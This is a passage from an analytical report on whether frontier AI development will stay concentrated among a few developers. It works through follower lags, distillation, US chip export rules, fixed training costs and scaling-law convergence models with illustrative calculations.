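Gundlach and colleagues' figures imply that effective compute grows 14-fold a year. At that rate, the leaders have 2.4 times the effective compute of a developer four months behind and 5.8 times that of one eight months behind. A developer with the leaders' methods and a tenth of their compute would be ten and a half months behind. Followers with a tenth of the compute who are only four to eight months behind must therefore be making up a factor of roughly 1.7 to 4 in other ways. If effective compute grows only eightfold a year, the factor is 2.5 to 5.

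Followers could make up this factor by inventing better methods than the leaders, and scarce compute gives them a strong reason to try. DeepSeek devised a way to compress the memory a model needs while it reads long texts, and a form of reinforcement learning that uses less compute and compares several answers to the same question. But leaders can adopt published methods as easily as anyone, and if both sides halve their compute needs, a tenfold gap stays tenfold. Leaders can also run more experiments and pay researchers more. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for living costs. Epoch AI points out that OpenAI and Google developed modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models, and expects compute-rich companies to keep innovating at least as fast as their rivals.

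Copying ideas is cheaper and often quick. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release, using limited public information. DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 four months after OpenAI first showed one. Just knowing that an idea works can help, because a company will then put much more effort into making it work too.

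However, even a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, while the leaders moved ahead. Z.ai and MiniMax also spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, so copying has not spared them the cost of research. Ideas and researchers move both ways between leaders and followers, which limits how much the followers can catch up.

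Distillation helps followers much more than leaders, because leaders have no stronger model to learn from. When DeepSeek trained Alibaba's Qwen models on outputs from its R1 model, the version with 32 billion parameters scored 94 percent on a mathematics benchmark, compared with R1's 97, and 62 percent on graduate-level science questions, compared with R1's 72. The smallest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 84 percent in mathematics but only 34 percent in science. Epoch AI found that distillation had cut the pretraining compute needed to reach a given quality by several times in science and by a factor of a hundred or more in mathematics.

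Savings from distillation are smaller and harder to measure across many skills. The open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only part of its recipe. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to the smaller GPT-5 mini only about 56 percent of the time, although the smaller model does much worse on some benchmarks. From this patchy evidence, Epoch AI guesses that distillation shrinks a tenfold gap by a factor of several but doesn't close it. The measured lags imply a factor of 1.7 to 4, which is consistent with that guess, though both estimates are rough.

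Distillation takes surprisingly little text. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude. But to handle many kinds of work, a model also needs reinforcement learning on its own attempts, which distillation cannot fully replace. Distilled models also tend to do better on particular benchmarks than in general, which may be another reason followers look weaker on private tests.

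How much Chinese developers distil is disputed. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Tom's Hardware (2026) reports that Anthropic later accused Alibaba of generating another 28.8 million between April and June. By September, Anthropic had linked nearly 200 million exchanges to suspected distillation. Anthropic has a commercial interest in these claims, and the increase may partly reflect better detection. Moonshot denies that distillation explains Kimi K3 and credits changes to the model's architecture.

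### Money and chips

Epoch AI thought the compute gap between American and Chinese developers had probably not changed much by April 2026, which would explain why the lag had stayed fairly steady. It thought the gap was unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, because of export controls and the difficulty of expanding Chinese chip production quickly. The gap could even widen, since American companies were building data centres that each cost tens of billions of dollars and hold millions of chips. Chinese developers have much less income to match this. The six leading ones earn about a tenth of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined AI revenue, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. If that is about $10 billion a year, it is roughly what Anthropic spends on compute in a quarter. But Chinese developers can also raise money from investors. Z.ai had revenue of $105 million in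 2025, and its market value was $65 billion by July 2026.

Chinese companies cannot legally import the best chips, even if they can afford them. For several years they instead rented them in data centres elsewhere in Asia. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that a US rule of October 2023 banned exports "for an entity" with its headquarters in China but did not expressly mention renting. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon became some of the largest importers of AI chips.

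A rule in force since 19 November 2026 closes this route. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere, that gives a Chinese company access to more than a set amount of computing power, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The limit equals about 750 H100s. At 40 percent of their peak speed, that many chips would take about seven months to repeat the training of Kimi K2.5 and over a century to complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, roughly the size of the largest in 2026. The rule counts linked sites together, so a company could not avoid the limit by renting small amounts from several data centres and splitting the work between them. The rule can also apply to chips that are already installed. Most shipments of such chips to the United Arab Emirates, and to five countries in South-East Asia and Latin America,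 now need a licence too, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

The rule's effect depends on how strictly the US government applies it. Some operators that already rent chips to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, and officials will decide case by case, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Moonshot and Alibaba have the most to lose because they depend most on overseas chips.

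Moonshot has released a major model about every six months. A person with knowledge of the company told Reuters that Moonshot expects the gap between releases to grow to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times). Its next flagship, Kimi K4, might then arrive around the middle of 2027.

Slower releases increase the lag even if each new model is as close to the frontier as the one before. Suppose a developer is a months behind on release day and releases a model every T months, while the frontier moves steadily. Its lag grows from a to a + T before the next release, and averages

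a + T/2.

Lengthening one Chinese developer's release interval from six months to twelve therefore adds three months to its average lag and six to its peak lag. The lag for Chinese developers as a group would grow less, because other Chinese developers release models in between.

Chinese chips could eventually make up for the loss, but probably not in 2027. Based on specifications from Tom's Hardware, matching the raw speed of one Nvidia Rubin would take about 17 of Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT chips, though matching its memory would take only two. Z.ai and DeepSeek are already working with Huawei on systems built from Ascend chips. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that 2027 is "a critical year" for finding out whether such systems can sustain long training runs. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the gap with the US to widen at first, but thinks switching to Chinese chips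 could later make Chinese developers less vulnerable to foreign restrictions. In the meantime, smuggled chips and computing capacity rented in Europe, where Moonshot is looking, could ease the shortage.

### Access to stronger models

Curbs on distillation may slow followers sooner than the chip rule does. Chan expects the curbs to affect post-training, and therefore the smaller updates between flagship models, while a shortage of chips mainly affects the large pretraining runs behind the flagships. But the curbs may delay flagships too. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters that it had planned to release in November 2026, and one of Reuters' sources partly blamed better safeguards against distillation. If the source is right, that is good evidence that Z.ai had been relying on other developers' outputs.

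The safeguards work best if every leading developer has them. As Anthropic's and OpenAI's models became harder to distil, Moonshot reportedly turned to Google's and Meta's. A leader could protect its outputs by not selling access to its best model, but it would lose revenue that helps pay for the next one. Tom's Hardware suggests that tighter safeguards could increase the Chinese lag to nine months, from between three and six. That is a rough guess but a plausible one, since on the calculation above, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would be about ten and a half months behind if it couldn't distil at all.

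### Decisions to publish weights

How far open-weight models lag also depends on which companies publish their weights. In July 2024, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that open-source AI was "the path forward". In April 2026, Meta released Muse Spark without its weights, though it reportedly planned to eventually offer open versions of its new models. Muse Spark scored 3.5 points higher on the ECI than Kimi K2.6, the best open-weight model in the table. If Meta had published the weights, the open-weight lag would have been about three months shorter, with no change in what any developer could build.

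Companies have switched between open and closed models in both directions. Baidu, a Chinese search company, abandoned closed models after DeepSeek's success with R1, while Alibaba offers its new flagship, Qwen 4, only through its own service. If Moonshot and Z.ai did the same as Alibaba, open-weight models would fall further behind the frontier even if Chinese developers did not.

A shortage of chips gives Chinese developers a reason to keep publishing their models' weights. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* explained in 2025 that Moonshot and DeepSeek lacked the computing power to serve all their users, and that open weights let foreign companies with better chips run the models for them. More chips would help these developers catch up with the frontier, but would also make it easier to keep their weights private.

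## If scaling continues, will frontier AI stay with a few developers?

If scaling continues, a handful of developers will probably still build all frontier AI in 2035. "Continues" here means that the scaling formula stays accurate and the leaders keep raising their budgets severalfold a year, which almost no one else could afford. Cheap models should eventually catch up on abilities with a ceiling, such as passing a fixed test, because each increase in compute improves a model less than the last. This is a serious argument against continued concentration, but it is wrong for most other abilities, and even on those with a ceiling, catching up can take until after 2035.

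### Fixed costs

Economists call an industry a natural monopoly if one firm can supply the whole market more cheaply than two. AI looks like a candidate because a developer pays to create a model once, however many people use it. If creating a model costs F and each answer costs c, one firm that gives Q answers spends

F + c·Q.

Two firms that split the customers spend 2F + c·Q between them, because each pays the fixed cost F. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, credit the argument that AI is a natural monopoly to the legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman, and then reject it. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, see a tendency towards concentration and examine the risk of "tipping", in which most of a market goes to one firm.

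The cost of training a frontier model is rising fast. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites an estimate that the cost of the final training run has grown 3.5-fold a year since 2020. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) projects that the cost of one run will rise from about $1.5 billion in 2026 to $18 billion in 2030. It assumes that compute per run grows 2.5-fold a year while each operation gets 25 percent cheaper annually. If a memory shortage limits that annual saving to 10 percent, the 2030 run would cost $38 billion.

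Goldstein and Salib answer that a fixed cost keeps rivals out only if it is large compared with the market. Even a $1 billion training run is small next to the $13 billion or more that OpenAI expected to earn in 2025. Their comparison can be made into a rough limit on the number of developers. If customers pay R in total, a share m is left after the cost of running the models, and each developer must spend F to stay at the frontier, then revenue can support at most

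n = m·R / F

developers. At the 40 percent gross margin that Epoch AI reports for Anthropic in 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic's $105 billion of annualised revenue would leave $42 billion. With F at $1.5 billion, the price of one training run, that is enough for 28 developers.

But the final run is a small part of what a developer pays for. In 2024 it took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute. If that share still holds, F is closer to $15 billion and n falls to about three. Including the experiments in F is enough to move the answer from "dozens" to "two or three", the two ends of CFR's scale. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that the $5 million DeepSeek reported for training its V3 model left out research, but argue that anyone can now repeat V3 for about that sum. That is true of V3, but the next frontier model needs research that nobody has done yet.

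Rising costs don't reduce n if revenue rises faster, and lately it has. You and Bye find that the two companies' combined revenue grew 3.5-fold in the first eight months of 2026. But the formula describes what the market could support if developers shared it equally, and they don't. By You and Bye's count, every other company devoted to building models was earning less than $1 billion a year when it last reported. Google and Meta can pay these costs from their other businesses, but hardly anyone else can.

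Sustaining dozens of frontier developers would be extremely expensive by 2030. If two dozen each paid for one training run at the projected prices, they would spend $430 billion to $910 billion in total, and about ten times that if they all experimented as heavily as OpenAI did in 2024. By comparison, total investment in AI is now approaching $1 trillion a year. Developers can skip some experiments by learning from the leaders, but they would then be behind the frontier.

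### Revenue that pays for the next model

*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes a loop in which compute produces better models, better models attract customers, and their payments buy more compute. Until recently, investors paid for much of that compute. In 2025 Anthropic had $4.5 billion in revenue and spent $2.7 billion running its models, which left $1.8 billion, less than half of the $4.1 billion it spent on training. Now that the two leading companies' revenue slightly exceeds their compute bills, customers could pay for much more of the next generation of models.

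The loop hasn't kept leading companies ahead, though. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $1 billion at the start of 2025 to a reported $65 billion in July 2026, overtaking OpenAI's. (The comparison somewhat favours Anthropic, because it counts the full price of sales through cloud platforms, while OpenAI counts only its own share.) Goldstein and Salib make a similar point about Google, which had the money, the data centres and the newly invented transformer in 2017 but was then overtaken by two start-ups. Both start-ups relied on outside capital, and a frontier model cost far less at the time. So the loop does little to preserve the ranking of companies already in it, but makes it much harder for others to enter.

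A similar loop runs on users' data. In the theoretical model of *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026), the industry tips towards monopoly once that loop is strong enough relative to how quickly data goes out of date. The paper argues that training on human feedback and synthetic data pushes the industry past that threshold. By contrast, Goldstein and Salib argue that recent changes in training have made large amounts of user data less important, because reinforcement learning depends on how many good practice environments a company's engineers build. They probably go too far, since logs of real work can help engineers build those environments, but the change they describe does make a monopoly based on data alone less likely.

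### Could a lead in research compound?

Leading developers now use their own AI to speed up research, so a lead might grow by itself. Suppose a follower is six months behind, and any developer whose AI reaches a certain level can then do research twice as fast. The leader speeds up first, and the follower does the same six months later. The follower is still six months behind, but the capability gap has doubled. At the frontier's recent pace of 14 ECI points a year, a six-month lag is 7 points, and at twice that pace it is 14.

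The lag itself will grow only if the follower gets less out of the same AI than the leader did. That is fairly likely, because research agents need so many chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that spending on coding agents by OpenAI's researchers was doubling roughly every month. A developer with a tenth of the budget would run out of money for agents much sooner. A leader could also keep its best research model to itself, so rivals couldn't use it or train on its outputs.

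However, followers can copy much of what a leader discovers, and there is little sign so far that one company is pulling ahead of the rest. Anthropic's research pace roughly doubled in the year to October 2026, yet Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta were all still ahead of every Chinese developer in November. One year is too short to rule out compounding, especially if most of the speed-up is still to come. Of all the proposed causes of concentration, compounding is the only one that could easily leave a single developer, and it has the least evidence.

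### How much of the frontier is compute?

If frontier performance came mainly from clever methods, a well-run company with a modest budget might get there anyway. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate the two. They took 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test covering many subjects. For a model with score y and training compute C, they estimated

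ln(y / (1 − y)) = b₀ + b·log₁₀ C + period + developer + remainder.

The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of a right answer. The period term captures the effect of methods that spread to everyone, the developer term captures the effect of a company's own "secret sauce", and the remainder is whatever is specific to one model. The estimate of b is 0.79, so ten times the compute multiplies the odds by 2.2. A model that scored 50 percent would then score 69 percent.

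They then compared the best model from their first period, Llama 2 70B, with the best from their last, GPT-4.5. The score rose from 30 to 85 percent, a gain of 2.5 in log-odds. Compute contributed 2.9, more than the whole gain. Shared progress added 0.7 and the developers' own methods 0.3, but GPT-4.5 did worse than its compute would predict, which reduced the gain by 1.3. By this method, compute accounts for 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier.

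That figure is probably too high. It relies on an outside estimate that GPT-4.5 used about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, eight times as much as Grok 4, the largest run on Epoch AI's list. If GPT-4.5 used no more than Grok 4, the contribution of compute falls from 2.9 to 2.2. The effect of compute also seems to weaken as models get larger. Among the larger half of the major developers' models, b is only 0.47, which on its own would cut the contribution to 1.7. With both changes, the contribution is 1.3, about half of the gain. Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis without the outside estimates and still found compute to be the main source of frontier progress. It is therefore safer to call compute the largest single factor than to say it accounts for 80 to 90 percent of the gain.

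The study also leaves out reasoning models, because nobody outside the companies knows how much compute they use while answering. Its data end in March 2025, just as those models were becoming dominant. Its main result is based on a single test. On a second test, of competition mathematics, compute's share was about 75 percent.

Below the frontier, by contrast, the compute needed to reach a low score of 15 percent (after correcting for guessing) fell 50-fold among major developers over the period, and nearly 8,000-fold including small developers. Some companies needed up to 61 times as much compute as others for the same result. Even within one company, the most efficient models got about 41 times as much out of their compute as the least efficient. Some of these savings may come from learning from stronger models, which the study counts as technique.

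Matching an old record therefore costs much less than setting a new one. Goldstein and Salib rely on this difference when they argue that AI is competitive, and they are right about most of the market, since most customers can use a six-month-old model. But they name only three, perhaps four, companies at the frontier.

### The case for convergence

Goldstein and Salib go further and argue that the scaling law itself works against monopoly. A huge increase in compute yields only a modest improvement, so a rival with much less compute will stay close for as long as the law holds. Gundlach and colleagues had already worked out the mathematics of this argument in 2025. Brandt and Segal hold nearly the opposite view, that scaling laws keep frontier AI with a few developers.

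In this comparison, a leader and a developer with a fixed budget both start with 10²⁰ FLOP, which cost about $1,000 in 2017. Cheaper chips (1.4-fold a year) and better algorithms (2.8-fold) increase the fixed-budget developer's effective compute 3.92-fold a year. The leader gets the same gains and also increases its spending 3.57-fold a year, so its effective compute grows 14-fold a year.

The starting reducible loss is 1070 × (10²⁰)^(−0.155), or 0.85. After t years the gap between the two is

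0.85 × (3.92^(−0.155t) − 14^(−0.155t)) ≈ 0.85 × (0.81^t − 0.66^t).

Each year the follower gets rid of 19 percent of its remaining reducible loss and the leader gets rid of 34 percent. At first the leader pulls away. Later it has almost nothing left to remove, and the follower closes in. The gap is widest when both losses are falling by the same amount per year, which happens at

t = ln(ln 14 / ln 3.92) / (0.155 × ln 3.57) ≈ 3.3 years.

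| Years | Follower's reducible loss | Leader's reducible loss | Gap | Follower's loss divided by leader's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 | 1 |
| 3.3 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.014 | 0.09 | 7 |
| 20 | 0.012 | 0.0002 | 0.01 | 52 |

The formula for the peak does not include the starting compute. The time to the peak runs from when the follower's budget was last enough to build a frontier model, which was 2017 for a developer with $1,000. For one that stopped at GPT-4's budget in early 2023, the gap would have peaked around the middle of 2026. The exponent has more effect on the timing, since the peak comes after about ten years with the much lower exponent from 2020 and after about three with the corrected Chinchilla constants.

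Gundlach and colleagues imagine an ideal judge who sees the probabilities that two models give to each token of a text and has to say, with 95 percent confidence, which model predicts better. The number of tokens the judge needs is about 2.65 divided by the gap in nats. The gap after ten years, 0.09 nats, takes 30 tokens, compared with 13 at the peak and 220 after twenty years. So even after twenty years, when the gap looks negligible, the judge can pick the better model from less than a page of ordinary text.

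The theory also fits the present poorly, at least as a guide to usefulness. Counting from 2017, the gap should have fallen to about half its peak by year nine, 2026, yet a developer with $1,000 cannot train anything close to the best models of 2026. The researchers' own data are mixed. On MMLU-Pro, the gap between the best model overall and the best one in a fixed price range shrank remarkably, but someone else had paid to train the models in that range, possibly with help from larger ones. When the researchers instead compared models of a fixed size, which more closely matches a fixed training budget, the gap seemed to stay constant or grow.

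### Measures with and without a ceiling

In July 2026 the same research group, including all three original authors, published a correction. Fogelson and colleagues show that whether the gap closes depends on how one measures capability.

If a measure rises with compute towards a ceiling, the gap between the leader and a follower eventually closes, because both approach the same ceiling. This is true of any test scored out of 100, and of loss, except that loss falls towards a floor.

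For measures without a ceiling, the dividing line is log log C, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. The logarithm of each developer's compute grows in a straight line:

ln C = t·ln g + ln C₀,

where g is 14 for the leader and 3.92 for the follower. The difference between the two lines grows by ln 3.57, or 1.27, every year. But the ratio between them settles down to ln 14 / ln 3.92, or 1.93. Taking the logarithm again turns that ratio into a constant difference of 0.66. A measure that grows like log log C therefore ends up with a permanent, steady gap. For measures that grow smoothly enough, the gap closes only if the measure grows more slowly than that.

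Log log C grows very slowly, rising only from 3.83 to 4.24 when compute increases ten-billion-fold, from 10²⁰ to 10³⁰ FLOP. But the ECI rises roughly linearly with log C, so a developer with a fixed budget falls further behind on it every year. The ratio in the last column of the earlier table also has no upper limit. It rises from 1.9 to 52 while the difference in loss shrinks almost to nothing, and it is the better guide for someone who cares how rarely a system makes mistakes.

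Chess has both kinds of measure. A cheap phone can now beat the world champion, so in matches against people the strongest engine has almost no advantage left. Playing strength has no such limit, or at least none that engines have reached. On the Elo scale, which chess players use, a player who is d points stronger expects to score

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

Suppose the champion is at 2,850, a cheap engine at 3,300 and an expensive one at 3,600. Against the champion the engines score 93 and 99 percent. Against each other, the expensive engine scores 85 percent. Now let both improve, the cheap one to 3,700 and the expensive one to 4,300. Both score over 99 percent against the champion, but the expensive engine now takes 97 percent of the points from the cheap one. Whether the cheap engine has caught up depends on whom it has to play. (Real engines draw a lot, which may eventually limit the advantage.)

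The same thing happens with work. Fogelson and colleagues take METR's time horizon, assume that it doubles every seven months, and follow a developer that froze its budget when GPT-4 came out in March 2023. With slightly different growth rates from those above, this developer moves along the leader's path at 55 percent of the leader's speed. At the start of 2035, their constants give the leader a time horizon of about 121,000 hours, or 60 years of full-time work, and the follower one of about 220 hours. The success rates look like this:

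| Length of task | Leader | Fixed-budget developer | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | Almost 100% | 97% | 3 |
| 1 working month | Almost 100% | 56% | 44 |
| 1 working year | 97% | 13% | 84 |

On four-hour tasks, the gap peaks at about 47 points around the beginning of 2028 and has nearly gone by 2035, when the gap on year-long tasks is still enormous. Every row eventually converges, as the theorem requires, but there is always a longer task on which the follower is far behind. Fogelson and colleagues call the results stylised, and the real trend has been faster than a doubling every seven months, so the dates are only illustrative.

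This matters for policy as well as for business. Some capabilities have a threshold, such as being able to guide a novice through a dangerous laboratory procedure. Cheap models will cross that threshold later, so restricting a rival's access to chips only delays the rival. For capabilities without a ceiling, such as how many targets an attacker can handle at once, the same restriction could keep the rival behind indefinitely.

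### What customers pay for

Whether the fixed-cost argument or the convergence argument prevails depends on the leader's revenue. If customers mostly want the same tasks done reliably, followers will reach that standard, prices will fall, and the leader will struggle to earn back the cost of its next model. If customers keep paying more for models that can handle longer projects, the leader can keep charging a premium and use it to fund the next model.

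The growth in revenue during 2026 could be consistent with either explanation. You and Bye suggest that it came from coding agents crossing a critical threshold in late 2025. Followers were only months behind and could cross it too. But the leaders' revenue kept growing quickly as rivals reached that level, which suggests that many customers wanted something better by then. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* predicts that the market will split, with a premium tier for the best models and thin profits on everything else. It warns that investors may be paying for data centres as though the premium tier were as large as the mass market. If so, the leaders' budgets could stop growing even if the scaling law still held.

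### When only rank counts

Sometimes a small lead is worth as much as a large one. Fogelson and colleagues give the example of a government contract that goes to whichever model scores highest. A leader with 99.1 percent gets the contract and a follower with 99.0 percent gets nothing, even though the two have converged by any ordinary standard. Their theorem doesn't cover such cases, because a developer's reward depends on its competitors as well as its own compute.

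Luck weakens this effect. Suppose each model's score varies around its true level with a standard deviation of one point. A model with a two-point lead then wins 92 percent of the time, but a model with a 0.2-point lead wins only 56 percent of the time. Followers will win a fair share of the prizes where ability has a ceiling and results are noisy, but luck matters less and less where ability has no ceiling, as in the chess example.

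Trading, litigation and cyber conflict are probably more like chess than an exam, because opponents adapt and look for each other's weak points. Gundlach and colleagues had already named adversarial settings as an exception to their argument. Governments that see AI mainly as a contest with other governments have good reason to keep funding frontier AI, even if the best model is only slightly better at non-adversarial tasks.

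### Do followers share the progress?

The convergence model assumes that every improvement in algorithms reaches everyone at once, but companies keep methods secret, and some methods help only those with a lot of compute. The table repeats the original calculation, but gives the leader all of the 2.8-fold yearly improvement and the follower only part of it. "Half" means half on a logarithmic scale, or 1.67-fold a year.

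| Algorithmic progress that reaches the follower | Largest gap | Gap after 10 years | Gap after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Half | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| None | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.30 |

With half the progress, the follower after twenty years is about where it would otherwise have been after twelve. Fogelson and colleagues point out that measures with a ceiling still converge eventually, provided the follower's progress doesn't stop altogether, but this could take a very long time. The lags measured in 2026 suggest that a good deal of progress does reach followers, through copying or distillation. If automated research produces more of the new methods, and developers never publish them, less may reach followers in future.

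The other assumption is that the task remains predicting a fixed body of human text, from which a model can learn only so much. Gundlach and colleagues say they are uncertain whether their argument applies to reinforcement learning and synthetic data, which let a model learn things that no human text contains. Average loss can also hardly change when a model gains an important skill. For example, answers to sums make up a tiny share of tokens on the web, so learning arithmetic has little effect on average loss, but it makes a model much more useful.

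### Convergence by 2035

By CFR's moving standard, the fixed-budget developer never reaches the frontier. In the example based on METR's data, it advances at 55 percent of the leader's speed, so its lag grows by more than five months every year. At the start of 2035 it would be where the leader was in September 2029, more than five years behind, although it would do four-hour tasks almost as well as the leader.

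A follower can keep its lag constant by raising its spending as fast as the leader does. The better Chinese developers have been doing roughly this, from a lower base. But it requires a budget that grows severalfold every year, which few organisations have. Convergence in Gundlach and colleagues' sense therefore makes past frontier capabilities very widely available without increasing the number of developers who can build today's frontier models. Whether that number is two or six depends on how revenue grows compared with the cost of development, which their model does not predict.

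The leaders can't sustain the spending growth assumed in the calculation until 2035 either, because it cannot outpace the growth of the world economy for that long. Once their budgets level off, a developer with a fixed budget would stop falling further behind in compute, but it would still have to close the existing gap.

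## If scaling slows or gets cheaper, will frontier AI spread?

If compute growth slowed, the leaders would stop pulling away. That would probably let a few more developers reach the frontier, but only those that could keep raising their budgets after the leaders stopped raising theirs. A breakthrough that made training much cheaper would do less to spread frontier AI than one might expect, because the leaders would also use it to build better models. In both cases, many more developers could eventually afford to build today's best models.

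### The crowded frontier

*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) explains how a slowdown could spread frontier AI. If pretraining reaches a limit, perhaps because good text runs out, and no other method raises general capability much, followers would catch up with the leaders. Catching up would also become cheaper, because the leaders would need fewer chips for pretraining and newer chips would cost less per calculation. Some of the leaders' researchers might leave to start their own companies.

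Large technology companies put billions into a single developer partly because scaling laws make the results fairly predictable. Caputo expects that if progress came from unpredictable ideas instead, investors would back many developers at once, as venture capital funds do.

Something like this happened after GPT-4. OpenAI had a clear lead in September 2023, but by November 2024, Korinek and Vipra report, 16 developers had models that beat the original GPT-4 on a leaderboard where users vote between answers. xAI had reached third place within 17 months of its founding. The top model was expected to win only 58 percent of votes against the fourth-placed one, but by the same formula it would have won 71 percent against the original GPT-4, so the frontier had moved while the others were catching up.

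*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) gives a theoretical reason for such crowding. In its model, developers divide their investment between capabilities such as maths and coding to win as many head-to-head comparisons as possible. With diminishing returns, a developer can gain more by improving where it is weak than a rival gains by extending its lead. The paper's leaderboard data also show an increasingly crowded frontier. But votes on everyday questions can miss large differences on harder work, such as Kimi K3's weakness in simulated cyberattacks.

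Caputo doubts that a crowded frontier would last, because developers would look for new ways to turn compute into progress, such as longer reasoning, synthetic data or automated research, and whoever had the most chips would regain an advantage. That is closer to what has happened since 2025. Reinforcement learning and inference compute raised capability well beyond what pretraining had achieved, and the leading developers increased their spending.

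### What happens to the gap when budgets stop growing

Suppose a leader has K times as much compute as a follower, and their yearly spending grows by factors of g and h. Cheaper chips and shared algorithms help both equally, so they cancel out. After t years the ratio of their effective compute is

K × (g/h)^t.

Fogelson and colleagues consider the case where only the leader's spending grows, so h is 1 and the ratio rises every year. If the leader's budget also stops growing, g is 1 too, and the ratio stays at K. A developer with a hundredth of the leader's compute in 2030 would then still have a hundredth in 2040.

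The follower catches up only if it keeps spending more. The table shows how many years catching up takes if the leader's budget is flat.

| Follower's compute at the start | Follower's budget stays flat | Budget grows 25% a year | Budget doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-tenth of the leader's | Never | 10 | 3.3 |
| One-hundredth | Never | 21 | 6.6 |
| One-thousandth | Never | 31 | 10 |

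The last column implies daunting sums of money. OpenAI expected to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026. If its budget stayed at that level, a follower that started with a tenth of it would have to spend $5 billion, $10 billion, $20 billion and $40 billion in successive years, and would overtake OpenAI's annual spending in the fifth year.

Microsoft and Amazon could afford that. Both own huge numbers of chips and have their own AI divisions, though Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* describes those divisions as apparently much less advanced than Google's and Meta's. If the leaders stopped raising their budgets, the companies that rent them chips would be among the most likely newcomers to the frontier.

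The formula suits developers that rent their chips, as OpenAI and Anthropic mostly do. For companies that buy them, the gap could widen for a few years after budgets freeze. A leader whose purchases of computing power have been growing fourfold a year bought three-quarters of its computing power in the past year. For a follower on a flat budget, which gains only from chips getting 1.4 times cheaper each year, that share is less than a third. As both keep buying, the leader's stock grows faster because it is still catching up with its new level of spending. If no chips wear out, the ratio between the two stocks eventually levels off at about 2.6 times what it was when budgets froze.

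So Caputo's argument is right only about the part of a leader's advantage that comes from being early. When effective compute at the frontier grows 14-fold a year, a leader has 3.7 times as much as a follower that does everything the same but six months later. If flat budgets also slowed algorithmic progress and growth fell to 1.9-fold a year, the leader would have only 1.4 times as much.

The advantage of a bigger budget doesn't fade like this. A follower with the leader's methods and a tenth of its compute is ten and a half months behind when effective compute grows 14-fold a year. If growth drops to 1.9-fold, the follower needs 3.6 years to reach the level the leader had at the start of the slowdown. Its lag has roughly quadrupled, though it is no weaker relative to the leader. After a slowdown, a lag of many months might therefore reflect a modest difference in capability.

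How much that difference matters depends on the task. On tests with a maximum score, the two developers will eventually look equal, but on the ECI the follower stays the same number of points behind.

### When training gets cheaper

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) separates two effects of cheaper training. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it. In the paper's example, training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance, including for the developer with the largest budget.

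Three hypothetical developers have training budgets of $10 billion, $1 billion and $100 million, and a new method cuts the compute needed for any result by a factor of ten. Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of what better algorithms add to the ECI implies that a tenfold saving in compute adds about 15 points. The developers' starting scores are invented.

| Training budget | Score before | Score after | Score after, if 165 is the maximum |
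|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 160 | 175 | 165 |
| $1 billion | 145 | 160 | 160 |
| $100 million | 130 | 145 | 145 |

Two developers can now reach 160, up from one, which is the access effect. But the frontier is now at 175, which only the largest developer can reach, and the gap between the top two is still 15 points. A second breakthrough of the same size would let all three reach 160 and move the frontier to 190.

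In the last column, a ceiling lets the leader use only a third of its gain, and the gap shrinks to 5 points. Pilz and colleagues give the example of software that reads handwritten digits, which was already over 99 percent accurate in the early 2000s, so later improvements hardly mattered. They add that a leader may keep its customers after losing its technical advantage, for example by building its model into products people already use.

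The example also assumes that everyone gets the new method at once. If the leader keeps it secret, the gap in the table doubles to 30 points. It also grows if the method saves more at large scale, as many past improvements apparently did.

A breakthrough would spread the frontier itself only if it reduced the value of more compute as well as the cost of training. Suppose a new kind of model could learn everything useful from the available data for $1 billion, and further spending added nothing. The first two developers would then build equally good models, and others could join them as chips got cheaper. This scenario requires both the breakthrough and Caputo's limit, because either one alone would leave the biggest spender ahead.

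### DeepSeek as a test

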